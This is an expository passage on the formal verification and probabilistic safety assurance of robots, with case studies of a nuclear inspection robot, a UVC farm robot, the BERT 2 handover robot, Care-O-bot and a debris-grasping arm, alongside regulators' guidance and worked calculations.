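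## A nuclear inspection robot: probabilities and what regulators ask for

The two rover studies dealt mostly with what a robot can and cannot do in a model. Where radioactive material is stored, people also need to know how likely a failure is, because no proof can rule out every skid or sensor fault. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers both what a robot can do and how likely it is to fail, using the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility. The researchers, from the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, modelled the robot as an illustrative scenario and did not report running a physical one.

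The robot is a small wheeled vehicle that visits four waypoints in a fixed order. At each one it measures the radiation, adds a timestamp and sends the reading to a remote monitoring station. It must stay out of forbidden zones, such as known radiation hot spots, and end the mission early if its battery runs low. A safety controller compares each radiation reading with two thresholds, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and sets one of three modes:

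| Mode | Radiation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | up to $R_1$ | Full speed; the controller accepts an operator's commands |
| Caution | above $R_1$ | Reduced speed along the same route; the controller ignores the operator |
| Emergency retrieval | above $R_2$ | The robot halts and waits for somebody to recover it |

### A small controller around complicated software

Navigation software combines maps, laser scans and camera images, and nobody can check it exhaustively. The safety controller is far simpler. It sits between the navigation software and the program that drives the motors, and forwards or blocks each command according to the current mode. If a bug makes the navigation software request full speed in a contaminated corridor, the controller blocks the request. The engineers can therefore prove that the robot slows down without proving anything about how the navigation software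 generates commands, as long as that software has no other path to the motors.

This protection depends on an accurate radiation reading. If the sensor reads too low, the controller leaves the robot in Patrol mode, as its specification requires. The architecture makes this worse because the software that converts sensor readings into green, amber or red is part of the navigator, which the controller is meant to supervise. A fault in the navigator could therefore produce a bad command and also suppress the warning that would have blocked it. Giving the controller its own sensor and conversion software would remove that weakness.

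It also depends on halting being safe. Halting is usually safe for a slow ground vehicle, but this robot halts where the radiation exceeds $R_2$. The radiation continues to damage its electronics, and a person may have to go in to fetch it. The operator cannot drive it out because the controller ignores commands in this mode. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe emergency retrieval as halting in both of their models, but as "immediate withdrawal" when they discuss regulation. Withdrawal would need quite different evidence from halting, since a robot can withdraw only if its navigation still works.

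### Refinement checking

The team drew the controller in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. A RoboChart diagram is a state machine, in which boxes represent modes and arrows show the conditions for switching between them. Roboticists have long drawn state machines, but *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) lists the usual drawbacks of ordinary ones, including their lack of precise syntax and meaning. A RoboChart diagram, by contrast, has a mathematical meaning, which the companion program RoboTool generates automatically. The diagram represents the robot's hardware only as a list of variables, events and operations.

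RoboTool translates the diagram into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that describes a program by the events it can take part in, such as receiving a reading or sending a speed command. A sequence of events is called a trace. The engineer writes the specification in CSP too, as a simple machine that produces every acceptable trace. A tool called FDR4 then checks that the controller can produce no others:

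$$\mathit{traces}(\mathit{controller}) \subseteq \mathit{traces}(\mathit{specification}).$$

The controller *refines* the specification when the specification allows every trace, or sequence of events, that the controller can produce. The mode-switch specification requires the next event after a radiation reading to be the matching speed command: 2 (full speed) after green, 1 after amber and 0 after red. Other events, such as an operator's request for a new direction, may occur at other times. The trace "amber, speed 1, red, speed 0" is acceptable. If the controller could produce "amber, speed 2", FDR4 would print that trace as a counterexample.

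A controller that does nothing passes a trace refinement check, much like the hospital cart that never moves, because it produces only the empty trace, which every specification allows. A controller that receives a red reading and then freezes before sending the stop command also passes. The team therefore also checked that the controller never reaches a state from which it can take no further step, and that it is deterministic, meaning that the same events always leave it with the same options. It passed both checks. The model had 209 states and 415 transitions in the untimed analysis, and 209 states and 624 transitions in a timed version, where a clock tick also counts as an event.

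The controller's model is far smaller than the inspection rover's because it contains no map or obstacles. The team wrote further properties in the same style, for example that the robot visits the waypoints in order and that the controller stays in emergency retrieval after entering it.

### Verifying a robot's decisions

The safety controller reacts to readings and makes no plans. Some robots have to decide more for themselves, such as whether to skip a blocked waypoint, wait, or go home. Engineers can still verify these decisions if they write them as rules. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, two of the researchers behind the inspection robot study, have long worked on this. In their approach the decision-making part of the robot is an *agent*, a program with explicit beliefs about the world, goals it is trying to reach, and plans that determine what to do in each situation. An agent for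 the inspection robot might contain these two plans:

- If the goal is to inspect waypoint 3, and the agent believes the corridor is clear, drive to waypoint 3.
- If the goal is to inspect waypoint 3, and the agent believes the corridor is blocked, report this and choose the next waypoint.

A model checker then runs the agent's program. Each time the agent consults its sensors, the checker tries every combination of beliefs that they could produce, so the engineers don't need a detailed model of the building. A typical property is

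$$G(B\,\mathit{blocked} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{go}),$$

where $B$ means "the agent believes that". In words: whenever the agent believes the corridor is blocked, it does not set off down it.

The proof establishes that the agent chooses correctly given what it believes. If the laser scanner misses a glass door, the robot drives into the door even though the proof is valid. The simulated Curiosity rover could likewise believe it was at a location when it was not. The guarantee is still useful because it covers the part of the software that takes over a human operator's job, and we also judge operators by what they did with the information they had. The proof also helps investigators locate the fault after an accident. If the agent's belief was true and the verified rule was the right one, the fault must lie in the hardware or in the software that carries out the decision.

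Checking is slow because the tool runs the real program many times. State explosion also limits how many beliefs an agent can have, unless engineers can exclude some combinations.

Farrell and colleagues describe similar work on Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of high-level rules control its movement, speech and lights, and researchers model-checked its decision-making. People in the house can create new behaviours through an interface. Because a new rule can interfere with an old one in ways its author may not expect, the team added support for verifying these behaviours.

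### The probability of a successful patrol

Some failures can't be ruled out, so it is more useful to find how often they happen. The team used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic models, with a discrete-time Markov chain. In this kind of model, each state has a list of possible next states, with probabilities that add up to 1 and depend only on the current state. PRISM finds the probability of eventually reaching an outcome by solving a set of equations, one for each state.

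Suppose that the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each of four moves, and that nothing else can go wrong. Let $x_i$ be the probability of finishing safely after $i$ moves have succeeded. Then

$$x_4 = 1, \qquad x_i = 0.99\,x_{i+1},$$

so the probability at the start is

$$x_0 = 0.99^4 \approx 0.961.$$

The robot avoids the forbidden zones on about 96% of patrols. PRISM calculates this number directly from the model, whereas a simulation could only estimate it from many runs.

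The published model has more ways to fail. These are its main parameters:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of entering a forbidden zone, per move | 1% |
| Chance of warning-level radiation after a move | 8% |
| Chance of critical radiation after a move | 2% |
| Battery use per move in Patrol / Caution | 20 / 10 points out of 100 |
| Minimum battery level for continuing | 30 points |

The robot passes three stops before its final move, and a critical reading at any of them should make it halt. If it always does, the probability of completing the patrol is

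$$0.99^4 \times 0.98^3 \approx 0.904.$$

The published PRISM code gives a different answer. It has one module for the navigator and one for the safety controller, and commands in different modules happen together only if they share a label. The command that moves the robot and the command that halts it have no labels. In a model of this type, when several commands are possible at once, PRISM picks one at random with equal probability. After a critical reading, the robot is therefore as likely to drive on as to halt, and if it drives on, the next reading replaces the critical one. Working through the code by hand gives these results:

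| Outcome | If the robot always halts after a critical reading | With the published code |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the patrol | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Enters a forbidden zone | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Halts after a critical reading | 5.8% | 2.9% |

The published code has the better completion rate because its robot drives away from half of the critical readings it should have stopped for. The RoboChart specification forbids this, since the stop command has to come straight after a red reading. Letting the navigator move only after the controller has responded is a simple repair, but the mismatch shows why the rover team needed a separate argument that their models described the same design. The inspection robot's two models also differ after the radiation falls. A green reading leads to full speed in the RoboChart specification, but in the PRISM code a robot that has entered Caution never returns to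 Patrol.

A better formula could have exposed the error. The team wrote its PRISM properties in a temporal logic with probabilities, in which $P_{\geq 1}[\ldots]$ means that something happens with probability 1. One property, according to its description, guarantees that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution. The formula is

$$P_{\geq 1}[F(\mathit{rad}=1 \wedge \mathit{mode}=1)],$$

where $\mathit{rad}=1$ is a warning-level reading and $\mathit{mode}=1$ is Caution. It requires every patrol to meet warning-level radiation at some point and be in Caution at the time, which is false for any patrol that meets no radiation. A formula that fits the description is

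$$P_{\geq 1}[G(\mathit{rad}=1 \rightarrow F\,\mathit{mode}=1)].$$

This formula also fails with the published code, but this failure is useful because it shows that the robot can drive away from a warning-level reading before the controller responds.

The battery limit, by contrast, never ends a patrol early with these parameters. Even if the robot stays in Patrol throughout, it has 40 points left before its last move, above the minimum of 30. The model therefore cannot be used to judge whether 30 is a sensible limit.

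### Where the probabilities come from

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite no measurements for their parameters, which is reasonable in an illustration. A real failure rate of 1% per move would be alarming, because the robot would enter a forbidden zone on about one patrol in 25. By the rule of three, even to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the site would need 300 moves without a failure, or 75 patrols.

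Running the calculation backwards is more useful. If the robot must stay out of forbidden zones on 99.9% of patrols, each move can have a failure probability of at most about 0.025%. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take 12,000 moves without a failure, which is more than eight years at one patrol a day. An engineer can therefore tell, before building anything, that testing the navigator won't be enough and that the forbidden zones need other protection, such as a physical barrier. The safety controller in the PRISM model provides no such protection, since the chance of entering a zone is the same 1% in Caution as in Patrol.

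The model also treats each move as independent of earlier ones. Real hot spots tend to stay where they are, and a robot with a wrong map may make the same mistake on every patrol. A hundred successes on one route would then be little evidence that the robot will succeed on another.

If the navigator includes learned components, the number may be unobtainable. The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) write in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the British regulator, adds that the likelihood of some failures may change when the developer retrains the component. An engineer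 can still put a guess into PRISM and see how much the result depends on it, but an assurance case should label the guess as an assumption.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

British nuclear sites operate under a licence with standard conditions. Condition 14, as quoted in an ONR guide for inspectors, requires the licensee to make adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design through to decommissioning. According to a separate ONR summary, other conditions require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and documentation to justify a modification or experiment at an existing facility. Sending a robot into a working store could plausibly fall under both of these requirements. The duty stays with the site's operator even if it buys the robot from a specialist manufacturer.

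Most of the conditions set goals and leave the means to the licensee. The ONR also describes its rules as technology neutral, and names autonomous surveying as one way AI could reduce harm to workers. A licensee can therefore use a formal proof as evidence but has no general duty to supply one. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper that ONR staff wrote with academics from Manchester and Maynooth, has a section on formal methods, so the regulator is familiar with the idea.

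The central test in Britain is that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Roughly, the licensee must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For an inspection robot, the comparison includes the radiation dose that a human inspector would otherwise receive. CNSC, ONR and NRC give a similar example of a machine that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. The chance that the AI damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower dose to workers. A robot with a known chance of failure can therefore be worth using if its failures are tolerable and there is a plan for recovering from them.

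The three regulators' paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and it concerns systems that learn from data. A hand-written safety controller would not count as AI under its definition, but the navigator around which it sits might. Several of the principles bear directly on this arrangement:

- Engineers should use the simplest technology that can do the job, because its failures are easier to understand.
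- Conventional systems can place limits on an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that trust rests on the whole architecture.
- Several independent and redundant layers should protect against an accident, so that safety never depends on one layer alone.

The inspection robot's controller follows the advice about limits, but it is only one layer of protection. Suppose it fails to stop the robot in 1 case out of 100, and a separate radiation switch that cuts power to the motors also fails in 1 case out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 case out of 10,000. If the controller and the switch share a sensor, that sensor's faults make both fail at once, so multiplying the two probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail.

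The joint paper also sorts AI systems into four regions by autonomy and by how serious a failure would be. Abeywickrama and colleagues match Patrol, Caution and emergency retrieval to regions two, three and four, which they read as increasing in autonomy and consequence. The match is loose, because failures in region three are serious but a person can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it, whereas in Caution the robot keeps moving and the controller ignores the operator.

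Adelard discusses protecting an AI component with guards, which place hard limits on its outputs, and monitors, which check its decisions. Both work best against obvious failures. Failures that are "plausible but wrong" are harder to catch. For example, if a position estimate puts the robot in the next aisle, every subsequent command looks normal. Adelard recommends that any assurance framework start with systems that have at most limited control before covering fully autonomous ones. It judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases, which is to identify gaps and challenges.

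### The British trial of 2025–26

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the ONR tested how such arguments might look in practice. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the project, in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through possible uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. They drafted fragments of mock assurance cases around three claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to do so. The trial covered AI that looks for defects in X-ray-type images of welds and AI that helps characterise and sort radioactive waste, but it did not include a patrolling robot.

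For the welds, the target was a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, at 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. The number of tests needed follows from the same algebra as the rule of three. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the probability of finding $n$ defects in a row would be $0.9^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=29$, so a system that finds 29 out of 29 representative defects meets the target. This test is much easier than 12,000 faultless moves, but a missed defect can lead to a radioactive leak. Test images of defects may also be scarce, because good manufacturers produce so few.

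One of the waste applications is a better example of layered protection. The AI identifies particular items by sight, with a detection performance of about 80%, and a separate gamma detector that uses no AI checks their radioactivity. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong category, and the operator wants to sort faster without introducing errors. At its current detection performance, the AI alone could not support a claim that no items will go to the wrong category.

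The ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position and that approval would depend on the detailed design. According to research the ONR commissioned and summarised, nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but many uses of AI are possible in combination with conventional technology.

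The ONR suggests stricter controls for new systems during commissioning and early operation. The operator can relax these controls as evidence accumulates. An inspection robot could begin under close remote supervision, on a route where it would be easy to recover if it got stranded. Its early patrols would also provide the first measured values for the probabilities in its PRISM model.

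## A farm robot among people: modelling human behaviour

The nuclear inspection robot patrols rooms that people mostly avoid, but robots on farms, in workshops and in homes share their space with people. Any proof about the safety of these robots therefore needs an assumption about what those people will do. In the cases below, researchers model people as partly random, as perfectly attentive, or not at all. Safety standards for industrial robots instead assume a maximum speed at which people approach.

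### Ultraviolet light in a strawberry tunnel

Short-wave ultraviolet light (UVC) suppresses powdery mildew, a fungal disease of strawberries, without chemicals, but it also injures human eyes. Growers need to repeat the treatment about once a week, and a wheeled robot can do this by carrying the lamps along the rows at night. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) sets out a 15-step process for assuring such a robot, from the first description of its job to checks during operation.

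The first step is a process model, which lists the robot, the people it may meet (trained or untrained), what they do, and the main source of risk, the UVC light. Hazard analysis then singles out the robot's move from one row to the next. A worker may walk up from the side, and the robot may detect the worker too late to switch off the lamp.

Adam, Ye and colleagues studied this hazard in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025), work they first presented in 2023. They divide the robot's surroundings into a red zone within 3 metres, where the light may cause harm, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres, and a green zone beyond that. In their hazard table, they rate late detection as critical and probable, and count any detection at under 3.6 metres as late. That leaves a margin of only 0.6 metres before the red zone, which a person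 walking at 1.6 metres a second covers in less than 0.4 seconds.

### People as probabilities

To estimate how often a late detection would lead to an injury, Adam, Ye and colleagues modelled the robot, its detector and a person as three state machines. The person starts out of range, and the model decides at random whether they continue into each zone:

| Type of person | Enters green | Enters yellow | Enters red | All three without turning back |
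|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Less aware | 70% | 70% | 50% | 24.5% |
| Aware | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |

The last column is the product of the others. "Deliberate" includes a curious visitor who doesn't know that the light is dangerous.

A high-performance detector notices a person 99% of the time in either zone, and a normal one 70% of the time in the yellow zone and 40% in the green. The robot pauses when it detects somebody. PRISM then calculated the probability of an injury at each time step $t$:

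$$P_{=?}[F(\mathit{human}=\mathit{inRed} \wedge \mathit{robot}=\mathit{transitionRow} \wedge \mathit{ticks}=t)].$$

This is the probability that the person is in the red zone at step $t$ while the robot is changing rows. Without a working detector, it exceeded 0.1. The normal detector reduced it by a factor of about 10 and the high-performance one by about 100. Adam, Ye and colleagues equate these reductions with Safety Integrity Levels 1 and 2 from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The scale has four levels, and each step up requires a tenfold lower probability that the safety function fails when needed. Making people more aware also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level. On these figures, a better detector reduces the risk more than louder warnings do.

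According to *RoboCertProb* (2024), the team first tried to write the PRISM model directly but struggled to represent a person, a robot and a detector that each act at their own pace. They then drew the model in RoboChart and generated the PRISM code automatically, which makes synchronisation mistakes like the one in the nuclear robot's model less likely.

The percentages for people are scenarios, not measurements from farms. The model represents the robot's lights and alarms only by lowering the chance that somebody keeps walking. If workers get used to the alarm and start to ignore it, the 30% in the table becomes wrong even though the robot has not changed.

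There is some evidence that obedience is hard to model with a single probability. Dixon's *Verifying Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment in which 40 people carried out tasks with a home robot that sometimes seemed faulty. The faults affected how reliable people thought the robot was, but didn't seem to affect whether they followed its instructions. That depended more on the task, especially on whether its effects could be undone. A more realistic model would therefore need different probabilities that a person obeys different instructions, such as "step back" and "switch off the lamp".

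### Five requirements, all satisfied

The later study concentrates on the safety controller. Camera software sends the controller a zone and a label, "trained" or "untrained", and the controller must respond within two time units:

| Requirement | Person | Zone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Trained | Green | Sound the alarm |
| R2 | Untrained | Green | Sound the alarm and slow down |
| R3 | Trained | Yellow | Sound the alarm and slow down |
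| R4 | Untrained | Yellow | Turn off the UVC light and stop |
| R5 | Either | Red | Turn off the UVC light and stop |

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro checked by refinement that the controller's design meets all five. The farm robot's specification includes deadlines, so a controller that ignored a detection would violate it when the clock ticked past the deadline. A controller that did nothing would have satisfied the nuclear robot's specification, which was untimed. They also checked that the farm robot's controller cannot get stuck and always responds to the same input in the same way.

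Every check passed within seconds. The study recommends the method for finding design faults early, but it reports no faults in this controller, so it gives no example of that benefit.

The proof starts when the camera software reports a person, so it does not cover anyone the camera misses. It also assumes the software labels that person correctly. The camera cannot see whether someone is trained, so the software has to rely on something like work clothing. If it labels a visitor in the yellow zone as trained, the controller follows R3 and leaves the lamp on.

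Even with perfect detection, a controller could satisfy all five requirements and still injure a trained worker, if any entry into the red zone counts as an injury, as it did in the earlier study. When the worker walks from the yellow zone into the red one, the lamp is still on as they cross the line, because only R5 turns it off. The milder response in R3 avoids unnecessary stops, but is justified only if trained workers stop walking when they hear the alarm.

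The deadline hides an assumption about walking speed too. The study doesn't say how long a time unit is. Suppose an untrained person walks towards a stationary robot at 1.6 metres a second, and the camera detects them as they enter the yellow zone. They reach the red zone after

$$\frac{7-3}{1.6}=2.5 \text{ seconds},$$

so a time unit can last at most 1.25 seconds. If the camera first notices the person at 4 metres, they are only 0.625 seconds from the red zone, and the unit would have to be about 0.3 seconds.

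### Checks in the tunnel

The team built the controller and a camera system on a real farm robot. In indoor tests, the neural network that classifies the camera images was right 94% of the time, which is above the 70% threshold from the concept study but below the 99% assumed for the high-performance detector. Accuracy on a set of images doesn't measure how likely the robot is to notice a moving person in time in a dark tunnel. The team also tested the robot outdoors and ran it in a tunnel with simulated UVC treatment, but gave no accuracy figure for those conditions.

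During operation, runtime monitors generated from the formal requirements check for violations and can stop the robot or raise an alarm. Engineers are meant to use near misses to correct the hazard analysis and the models. The study reports no violations or near misses from regular operation, so it doesn't show how well this feedback works. A literature review that Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro cite found that only 8% of relevant papers combined model checking with runtime monitoring.

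A monitor that relies on the robot's own camera will miss the same people the controller misses, but it can still test other assumptions. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a monitor for a simulated service robot that checks whether the assumptions made at design time still hold. On the farm, a similar monitor could flag anybody who moves faster than 1.6 metres a second or keeps walking after the alarm.

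### How much distance a robot needs to stop

Industrial safety standards avoid guessing what people intend. They assume that a person may walk straight at the robot, and require enough distance for it to stop first. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people:

$$S_p(t_0)=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

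$S_p(t_0)$ is the protective separation distance at the current time $t_0$. If the person is closer than this, the robot must already be stopping. For example, a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre a second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, and travels 0.2 metres while stopping.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
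|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while stopping | 0.2 m |
| $C$ | How far part of the body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Added separately |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Added separately |
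| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | Added separately |

The first three terms add up to 1.1 metres. The allowances for intrusion and sensor error come on top.

The walking speed comes from another standard, ISO 13855. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard sets 1.6 metres a second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. Using the higher value raises the total in the example to 1.3 metres.

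Now suppose somebody runs at the robot at 3 metres a second, and the robot begins to react when they are 1.1 metres away. If it brakes evenly, they collide after about 0.29 seconds, while the robot is still moving at roughly half its original speed. The calculation was correct, but it proved only that the robot stops in time if nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres a second.

The distance a robot must keep from a person also depends on the robot's own condition. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker braking, a reaction 0.06 seconds slower and 0.1 metres of extra sensing uncertainty raise the required distance from about 1.9 to 2.86 metres. The weaker brakes account for 0.7 metres of the increase, because both the person and the robot keep moving for longer. A distance of 2 metres, which was enough before these changes, would now be too short.

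In 2025, most of ISO/TS 15066 became part of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot applications. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the separation formulas are now in Annex L, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet. But the standard excludes places open to the public, the movement of mobile platforms and hazardous non-ionising radiation, including ultraviolet light (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover the farm robot. Adam, Ye and colleagues point instead to ISO 18497, on highly automated farm machines.

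The formula would not be enough for the farm robot anyway, because stopping the wheels doesn't turn off the lamp. The robot has to detect a person at 3 metres plus the distance by which the gap between them shrinks before the lamp goes off. For moving machines in general, ISO (2024) added a calculation to ISO 13855 for cases where the person's direction of approach is unknown.

### A handover that failed one time in eight

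The BERT 2 robot, which hands table legs to a co-worker, illustrates the effect of leaving ordinary mishaps out of a model. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, asked how often the handover succeeds. They set target success rates of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

The first PRISM model assumed that the person always looked at the leg, put a hand on it and pulled. The three sensors that check this were each guessed to be right 95% of the time. The calculated success rate was 99.9995%, because the modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds until all three sensors agreed.

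The simulated robot succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts. It sometimes dropped the leg before the handover, a failure the PRISM model did not include. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry a leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg only three times, so drops were more frequent in simulation than in reality.

Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times and lost track of their hand three times. The missed pulls were gentler than the others, which explains why the first model's predicted success rate was so high. It treated each reading as an independent chance of success, but a person who pulls too gently probably does so throughout the attempt. The farm robot's model has a similar weakness, since a detector that misses somebody behind a plant in the green zone may well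 miss them again in the yellow.

The team corrected the simulator's physics and sensor errors and ran it 500 times. It now succeeded in 87.8% of runs, and it revealed a new fault. In one run, the control software crashed because it couldn't connect to the motion planner. Finally, they changed the PRISM model so that each sensor took only one reading, and added the drops and the crash:

$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880.$$

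The factors are the probabilities that the robot registers the pull, locates the hand, keeps hold of the leg and doesn't crash.

| Method | First estimate | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 100% | Coverage of every run of the model, but no fault that the other methods had missed |
| Simulation | 80% | Dropped legs, which the first model lacked, and a rare software crash that never occurred in the trials |
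| Physical trials | 88% | Missed pulls, lost hand positions and a realistic rate of drops |

The team used failure rates from the trials to adjust both the simulator and the model, so the three results are not independent and their final agreement is less impressive than it looks. With 88 successes in a hundred trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 80% to 93%. That range still supports the team's conclusion that the robot meets the laboratory target and misses the factory one.

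The volunteers were also unusually cooperative. Eight of the ten had a background in robotics, and everyone practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. As a result, the trials never tested one of the main safety requirements, that the robot must not release the leg if the person isn't ready. In the PRISM model, this requirement always held, but the modelled person was always attentive. The team had also set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero because none occurred in the trials, but none could have occurred when every volunteer was ready. The result therefore doesn't show what the robot would do with a distracted worker.

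Other requirements depended on speed and distance, which the PRISM model did not represent. The robot sometimes exceeded its starting speed limit in both the simulation and the trials. The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, but the real volunteers did, so only the trials could test the speed limit for close contact.

### A home robot that residents can reprogram

The model of Care-O-bot, the home assistant at the University of Hertfordshire, contains no person. The robot chooses among 31 default behaviours, each with a condition, a list of actions and a priority from 0 to 90. It runs one at a time, giving precedence to those with higher priority. For example, if the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds according to a sensor, and the robot hasn't yet alerted anybody, it drives to the living room and says "The fridge door is open!"

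Dixon and her colleagues translated the behaviours into a model with 130,593 reachable states. They first checked whether an open fridge always leads to the announcement, and found that it doesn't. They then found that it does if the robot has already selected the fridge behaviour. Neither result shows that anyone is in the living room to hear the announcement.

The team found a small bug, a flag set to the wrong value, by reading the behaviours rather than by model checking. Dixon notes that the properties mostly concerned scheduling and that it would be better to check the robot's actual requirements.

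Residents build their own behaviours from the robot's existing actions. Suppose one of them tells the robot to wait by the sofa whenever somebody is sitting there, and gives this a higher priority than the fridge warning. As long as somebody stays on the sofa, the robot may never deliver the warning. More generally, a new behaviour can block an old one if it has higher priority and

$$\mathit{condition}_{\text{old}} \rightarrow \mathit{condition}_{\text{new}},$$

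because the new behaviour is then available whenever the old one is.

The researchers built a check that compares the priorities and conditions of a new behaviour with those of the existing ones and shows possible conflicts to the resident. In a user study, participants found the interface significantly more helpful for understanding and resolving conflicts with the check than without it, and they needed no technical background. The check can reveal that a behaviour will never run, but not that running it would be dangerous. The model-checking results also apply only to the behaviours in the model, so the team would have to repeat the verification after a resident adds a new one.

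## A debris-catching robot arm: verifying a system that already exists

About 18% of the catalogued debris in orbit consists of launch products such as spent rocket stages. One way to remove a stage is to send a spacecraft whose robot arm grips the stage by its engine nozzle and pulls it in. In 2019 the roboticists Nikos Mavrakis and Yang Gao published software that decides where to grip. They then worked with specialists in formal methods to verify it. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the process.

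The robot arm's software was almost complete when verification began, so the team first had to work out what the existing program was supposed to do. The indoor rover's team, by contrast, could redesign the rover whenever the hazard analysis showed a need.

### Working backwards from the program

A depth camera gives the program a point cloud, which is a set of points in three dimensions on the surfaces in view. The program then finds a grip in five steps:

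1. It discards every point beyond a set depth, which should leave only the nozzle.
2. It thins out the remaining points and drops isolated ones.
3. It measures how smooth the surface is around each point.
4. It groups neighbouring points of similar smoothness into patches and calculates a gripper position for each patch.
5. It picks the best position according to fixed criteria, such as the angle between the fingers and the surface.

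The team drew the system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which describes hardware and software components and the data that passes between them. Steps 1 and 2 prepare the image and the other three choose the grip, but the Python code handled all five in one block. The team split the block in two so that they could write requirements for each half's inputs and outputs and monitor them. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the more modular a system is, the easier it is to verify. It also helped that the program's developers were on the team and willing to change it.

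### Twenty requirements

The team started with two requirements for the whole system. The spacecraft shall grasp the target at the best grasp point and draw it closer (R1), and it shall not collide with the target (R2). They derived 18 detailed requirements from these and wrote all 20 in FRET's restricted English. An earlier attempt that covered only the software had produced three requirements.

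Having a finished program helped, because the team could run it to find cases that broke a requirement. They also say the system was too novel for them to specify individual components without an implementation to look at. Working in this order risks producing requirements that describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

Some of the formulas allow more than a reader would expect:

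| Requirement | Formula | What the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| R1.5.2: generate several candidate grasp points | number of candidates ≥ 0 | No candidates at all |
| R1.8: capture the target at the best grasp point | captured → contact point = best grasp point | Never capturing the target |
| R2.1: spacecraft and target shall not have equal positions | position of spacecraft ≠ position of target | Contact between two bodies whose reference points are still apart |

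The first formula is true of any program, because a list can't have a negative length. In the experiments, the team checked for collisions more carefully than R2.1 requires, by monitoring the distance between each of the arm's joints and the grasp point.

The requirements are also imprecise about timing. Farrell and colleagues' 2025 retrospective on the project lists 17 of the 20 requirements as having no explicit timing, which FRET interprets as "eventually". The requirement that the point cloud shall not be empty is therefore satisfied if the camera delivers one non-empty cloud during the whole mission. The monitor for this requirement checks every cloud, which is surely what the team meant. But the team built the monitors by hand, so the tools did not guarantee that the monitor and the FRET formula would agree.

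The team proved five of the requirements and monitored eight, including one they also proved. They covered three others through the experimental set-up or by watching the arm. The remaining five are either parents of these requirements or more detailed versions of a monitored one.

### Proving the choice of grip

For the proofs, the team translated the grip-finding code by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. Dafny proved every property automatically once they had supplied suitable loop invariants. The proof about choosing the best candidate is typical. The program goes through the list of candidates and remembers the best so far, and the invariant after $k$ candidates is

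$$\forall j<k:\ \mathit{angle}(\mathit{best}) \leq \mathit{angle}(j).$$

If the next candidate has a smaller angle, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise nothing changes. The invariant holds in both cases, so at the end of the list the stored candidate has the smallest angle. This alone doesn't show that the angle is within the 20 degrees the requirements allow. If no candidate meets the ideal score, the Dafny model returns the first one in the list, and it raises the "no grasp" flag only if there are no candidates.

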